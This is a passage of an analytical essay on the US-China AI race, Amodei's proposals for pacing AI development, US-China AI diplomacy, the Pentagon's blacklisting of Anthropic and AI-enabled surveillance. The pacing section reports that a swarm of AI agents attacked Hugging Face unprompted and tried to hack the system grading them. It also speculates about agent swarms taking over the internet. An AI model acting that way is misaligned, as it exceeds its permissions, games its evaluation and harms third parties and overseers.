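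These objections apply mainly to a country that puts speed before everything else. A government can accelerate without racing in this sense if it issues data-centre permits faster but keeps its safety tests and its power to stop a dangerous project. Researchers would still have less time, but the government could act on what they find.

A country that doesn't race may want another way to stop a rival that does. In 2025, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both warned Washington about China's progress in AI, proposed one with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Under their proposal, states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. They compared a race among several powers to "global Russian roulette" and warned that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing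 control" rather than fall behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study, but they expect it to help only temporarily. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer large data centres that an enemy could attack. A government could also misjudge what its rival is training in a data centre, bomb it, and start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

### What China is trying to do

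The case for racing is much stronger if China is already racing to superintelligence. Beijing's main AI strategy doesn't mention superintelligence, and its stated targets are about using AI. Beijing wants AI in 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). State-led funds back the AI industry on a very large scale, but a government might do that for any industry it considered important.

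In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed signs that no race to AGI had begun anywhere. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy of the early nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the United States is racing consistently, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

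Some of these signs have weakened. Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models private, and US officials have tightened the rules on chips again. In September 2026, one of China's top security officials accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Officials might use such language before a race, but they also use it when discussing trade.

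A secret programme would not appear in China's public plans, but it would need a great many chips, which China lacks, and a data centre large enough to matter is hard to hide from satellites. The evidence suggests that the Chinese government badly wants advanced AI and doesn't want to depend on anyone else for it, but has not put superintelligence ahead of its other goals.

China doesn't seem certain to race regardless of what other countries do, so American policy can probably still influence it. However, a country can build superintelligence without aiming for it. A Chinese company that keeps copying the leaders' methods will reach any given level of capability some months after them, whatever the government plans. The evidence about China's aims is therefore a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't show that the United States could safely stop for several years.

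### The case for a wide lead

Some people who worry about accidents conclude that the leading country should get as far ahead as possible, because a country with a long lead can slow down to take precautions and still be ahead. If two countries are nearly even, either one would risk falling behind by taking an extra month for testing.

*Racing to the Precipice* supports this. When every team knows every other team's capability, let *Δ* be the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is then worth *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than

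*Δ* / *e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to its lead divided by *e*, the hostility between the teams. If *e* is 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 25%, and a lead of 0.6 allows 75%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because a country could "cash in" part of it for safety. He expected Washington to use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would first have to build superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to get Beijing to accept American rules, or overthrow its government without intolerable losses. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Even if all this worked, an American monopoly on superintelligence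 could help a dictator take power at home.

Another problem is that widening the lead may increase the hostility. In the formula, a policy that doubled both *Δ* and *e* would leave safety unchanged. China can also retaliate. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, points out that Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

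The second-best team may also be American. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If so, *Δ* measures the gap between those two, and doubling the distance to China gives neither of them more time. They presumably fear each other's success less than the US government fears China's, so *e* should be smaller between them. But each still loses customers and investors if the other gets ahead. A wide lead over China gives American companies more time for safety only if they slow down together, by agreement or because the government makes them.

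### The 2026 dispute over pacing

Whether racing is the right response became a public dispute in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

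In January, according to Semafor, Amodei had written that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In the September essay he put more weight on care for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack into the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers.

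His plan didn't require anyone to stop training models. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, admitting outside evaluators, without waiting for its competitors.

In the essay, Amodei also asked the American government to slow China down. NDTV reported that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Russian state outlet's reprint of Chinese state media, quotes him as saying that his measures could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. His plan is therefore a version of the wide-lead argument, but it adds a way to make American companies use the lead for safety, which Aschenbrenner left to the government's goodwill.

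Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would do little about Amodei's main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

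Their support is still informative, because a slowdown in the United States would reduce these companies' revenue, and each would prefer its competitors to slow down first. Their support is also what one would expect if the people in the race were frightened by it but would each stop only if the others did. But large companies can also gain from limits that keep smaller ones from catching up.

On 14 September, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there.

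The slogan is true only if the winner can control the AI it builds. In the worked example, the racing country finishes first nine times out of ten, and a fifth of those wins end in catastrophe. Trump didn't say why he thought that risk was small, and the slogan contains no reason why a country in the lead would lose by using some of that lead for safety work.

NDTV points out that Trump shares Amodei's wish to keep China from catching up but has been more willing to sell it chips and less willing to slow American companies. Someone who thinks that winning AI decides everything would find the chip sales harder to justify than the reluctance to slow American companies.

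The Chinese government also rejected the essay. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, also state-run, wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

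The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else, so a country can do both. But the criticism has merit, because Chinese leaders have little reason to slow down if they believe the purpose is to keep them behind. They also have an interest in objecting, since a government that wants to catch up gains from dismissing every limit as containment.

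In November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for American legislation. He wanted laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies. He also wanted speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. He again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He noted that the White House had since issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. The administration had moved some way towards his views on checking AI companies, but not on slowing them down.

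### Talks between Trump and Xi

Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, ten days after rejecting a slowdown in AI development. That morning Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China's position was the same. He wrote that his guardrail was the Department of Justice. Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

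At the talks, the two governments set up a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and promised to establish a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both agreements but used the ordinary term, AI.

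The channel could be useful if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing might take it for an attack, and Washington would need to explain quickly. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked how the agreement defines an incident and "who sits at each end". The channel also relies on each government knowing what its own companies' agents are doing.

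In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to discuss how to test advanced models before release. He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than the principle on nuclear weapons that Xi and Biden agreed to in 2024. But the details come from an American official. In Xinhua's account, as Rediff reports it, Xi said only that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Limiting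 the rule on autonomy to "major" actions could also exclude most drone strikes. Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability but let people keep using today's safe applications. Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in America's lead, which is some support for the view that a lead can help with safety.

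Any treaty would need inspections, which would show each side how capable the other is. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, this knowledge makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous, because a country that learns its rival is close may take fewer safety precautions. It does less harm when hostility is low. But without inspections, neither side can know whether the other is complying, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

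Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States share its AI safety research with China, a step that needs much less trust. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet weapon in the wrong hands would have endangered Americans too. A Chinese company that lost control of its AI would be a similar danger. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI model obey its developers also makes it more useful to them, whereas a lock doesn't improve a warhead. Sharing such a method with a Chinese lab that works with the police would give it a more obedient model for surveillance.

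## What the argument does to rights in democracies

The argument for racing assumes that democracies will use AI within limits that their rivals lack. If racing leads them to drop those limits, winning will protect less than the argument's supporters promise. To guard against this, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

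According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei considers two uses of AI entirely illegitimate: mass surveillance and mass propaganda directed at a country's own people. He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy, because a democracy may need them to defend itself. His main worry about these is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

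Amodei's rule permits much more abroad, where he wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". It therefore protects citizens from their own government but leaves out most foreigners, although human rights are supposed to belong to everyone.

### Who could enforce the rule

Congress is the obvious candidate to protect civil liberties, and Amodei has asked for new laws or even a constitutional amendment to do so. Existing law has a large gap. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But American agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without a warrant. The House passed a bill to stop this in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Until recently, an agency that bought records on millions of people lacked the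 staff to read most of them. A language model could read them all, and the agency wouldn't need a new law to use one this way.

A supplier can also write the rule into its contracts, as Anthropic did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that this gives the supplier little power. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a special version of the company's model. Anthropic can't see what officials ask the model, and can't change it or switch it off once it is installed. If the Pentagon broke the contract, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

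Current AI models can't be relied on to refuse forbidden requests. In November 2026 the evaluation firm Vals AI showed leading models battlefield images and asked them to mark the military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of its responses. When shown satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where US missiles reportedly hit a school in February, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target 69% of the time, while OpenAI's models never did. Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to build targeting software, and the company called the results "not acceptable".

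The test shows that Anthropic had not built its own rule into the models it sells to the public. It doesn't show how Claude Gov would behave, and marking an image is very different from firing a weapon.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had worked closely with the military before their dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance while those exclusions were in force.

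In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. In January, according to Defense One (2026), Hegseth used his AI strategy to order officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security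 and essential. Amodei replied publicly that his company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have covered even work unrelated to the military. On 3 March, Hegseth issued formal determinations under two different laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying them, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

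### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the two laws send disputes to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reason to think that Anthropic would do so, since the government had by then largely dropped its claim that the company could tamper with Claude after delivery. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Her order still allows the Pentagon to end its own contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

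The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. He also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

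The two courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated, but both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says that Lin's injunction against the broader measures remains in force, while the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Neither court ruled on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

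The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A week earlier, Claude had still been helping with operations against Iran, according to people quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. If officials relied on Claude in a war for seven months, it is hard to believe they thought it might sabotage them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he expected the court to grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Other parts of the government still want the company's models. On 1 December Anthropic began offering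 Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on the democratic principle that elected officials should set military policy. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts can stop officials who break them. If unelected executives such as Amodei could forbid lawful uses of their products, military policy would depend on which company happened to make the best model. Some people who like Anthropic's restrictions would object if another company refused to let its AI help defend Taiwan.

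Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. A commander under missile attack should not have to do that. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared losing lives if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the judges found this fear reasonable. There was some evidence for it, since Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though they were using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without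 human involvement.

Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. It argued that it knew its own model's failings and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The democratic principle is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but it does not support Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor. The principle is also weaker on surveillance than on weapons, because "lawful" includes whatever Congress has not yet forbidden, and the executive often interprets surveillance law in secret. If Parnell was right that mass surveillance is already illegal, Anthropic's exclusion of it would have barely restricted the Pentagon.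 But a contract is a poor substitute for a law, because Anthropic could drop the exclusion next year, and the Americans it protects would have no vote on that and might not hear of it.

The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI makes its position harder to understand. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for "mass domestic surveillance" or "to direct autonomous weapons systems". If those limits bind the Pentagon, it accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, but if they only restate existing law, they add no protection. Amodei took the second view in a leaked memo to his staff and called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business Anthropic was losing.

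### Surveillance in the United States

American immigration enforcement shows what a democracy can do with AI under existing law. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the data company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for a system to help choose and track people for deportation. That same year, the news site 404 Media reported that ICE officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people by scanning their faces. It later published a government document stating that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

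Palantir also supplies Claude to government customers on classified networks. The Decoder points out that this doesn't contradict Amodei's exclusions, though his products could still help strengthen autocracy at home. None of this shows that ICE has used Claude to find migrants. But an exclusion that protects Americans doesn't cover many of the people ICE is looking for, and an officer who scans a crowd for migrants also scans citizens.

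American police methods resemble those in Xinjiang. In both places, officials combine databases, identify people by their faces and give officers lists of names. The systems differ in scale and in the legal recourse people have. Nobody flagged by the police platform in Xinjiang could have won a settlement like the one Robert Williams reached with Detroit in 2024. Detroit police wrongly arrested Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after a false facial-recognition match, and he sued the city. In the settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

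### What European law forbids

European police use facial recognition too. In Britain, South Wales Police scanned crowds on a Christmas shopping street and at an arms fair. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who had been at both, took the force to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the scanning unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. The force had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling left the technology legal. South Wales Police wrote better rules and resumed scanning, and London's police now use facial recognition regularly.

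The European Union, which Britain has left, went further in its AI Act. Since February 2025 the Act has banned several uses of AI outright:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database;
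- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

Some of these resemble what the Chinese police have bought or tried to build. The Act also forbids police to use real-time facial recognition in public, except to find certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use needs permission from a court or an independent authority, within 24 hours in urgent cases, and the country must have passed its own law to allow it. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

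The AI Act has looser rules for searching recorded footage for a face than for scanning faces in real time. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, an offence punishable by a fine of about €500. The offence is far too minor to permit real-time scanning under the Act, but a government can claim that checking photographs the next day isn't real-time. The Act did less to protect the marchers than the size of the crowd and a later election did. Over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police then announced they would not fine them. Voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026.

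Later changes have kept the European bans but postponed other protections. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI, which were due in August 2026. The following May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most such systems. They also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The postponed rules include the requirement that police get authorisation when they search recorded footage for a suspect's face.

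### Correction and erosion

One reading of these cases is that democracies differ in kind from authoritarian states, because courts, journalists and voters can correct an abuse. Bridges and Williams were ordinary people who forced the police to change their rules. Anthropic defied the defence secretary, won an injunction against him and is still in business, which no Chinese company could expect to do. Even when the Pentagon won in Washington, the court published its reasons and a dissent.

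The other reading is that competition is weakening those limits. The Pentagon replaced a supplier that insisted on restrictions by signing contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Seventeen former national-security officials warned in a court filing that no company can promise to keep its products safe if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A company that watched this dispute has good reason to accept "all lawful uses" terms without arguing.

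Both readings can be true, because correction takes time and depends on someone finding out. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned the details from Edward Snowden twelve years later, in 2013, and Congress ended the programme in 2015. AI could make the secret period worse. Software can examine far more people before anyone stops it, and it needs fewer officials, so fewer people could tell a journalist.

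Democracies differ in kind from authoritarian states, but only as long as their courts and press can do their work. These institutions also protect Americans and Europeans much better than they protect an Iranian or a migrant whom American or European governments are using AI to find.

### How much of this the race explains

Governments can loosen limits on AI for reasons unrelated to China. The best evidence that the race argument caused a change would be that officials cited rivals when they made the decision, and that the rule they changed had plausibly slowed AI development.

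Hegseth's military policy comes closest. His January memo (Department of War, 2026) opens with Trump's policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI, and he launched the strategy by warning that no adversary must be allowed to exploit the technology. Air University quotes him announcing a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive non-statutory requirements if they slow AI down. The order for "any lawful use" is part of the same strategy. Even there, competition was not the only motive, since the memo's section on responsible AI also attacks diversity programmes and "utopian idealism".

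The punishment of Anthropic is a much weaker example, because a government with no foreign competitor could have behaved the same way. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentions China or any other rival. Trump complained about a "woke company", and Hegseth about arrogance and a veto over military operations. Michael's memo cited the restrictions and the company's hostility in the press. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was responding to a contract dispute.

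The race explains almost none of the police surveillance. ICE wants to deport people, British police want to catch suspects, Orbán's government wanted to stop a Pride march, and the NSA was looking for terrorists. The race partly explains the European delay. The Commission wanted to make European companies more competitive, but it also said that the technical standards they needed were not ready.

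The race argument has most clearly influenced rules for companies, where lobbyists have cited China to oppose privacy bills and state AI laws. It may affect government surveillance indirectly, by encouraging companies to build powerful models and governments to buy them. That effect would be hard to detect, because an official who uses such a model to find migrants has no need to mention China.

The argument can also support restraint. The seventeen former officials defended Anthropic after it had refused to drop its limits. They told the court that excluding the company could deprive the government of access to advanced AI while the United States competes with China.
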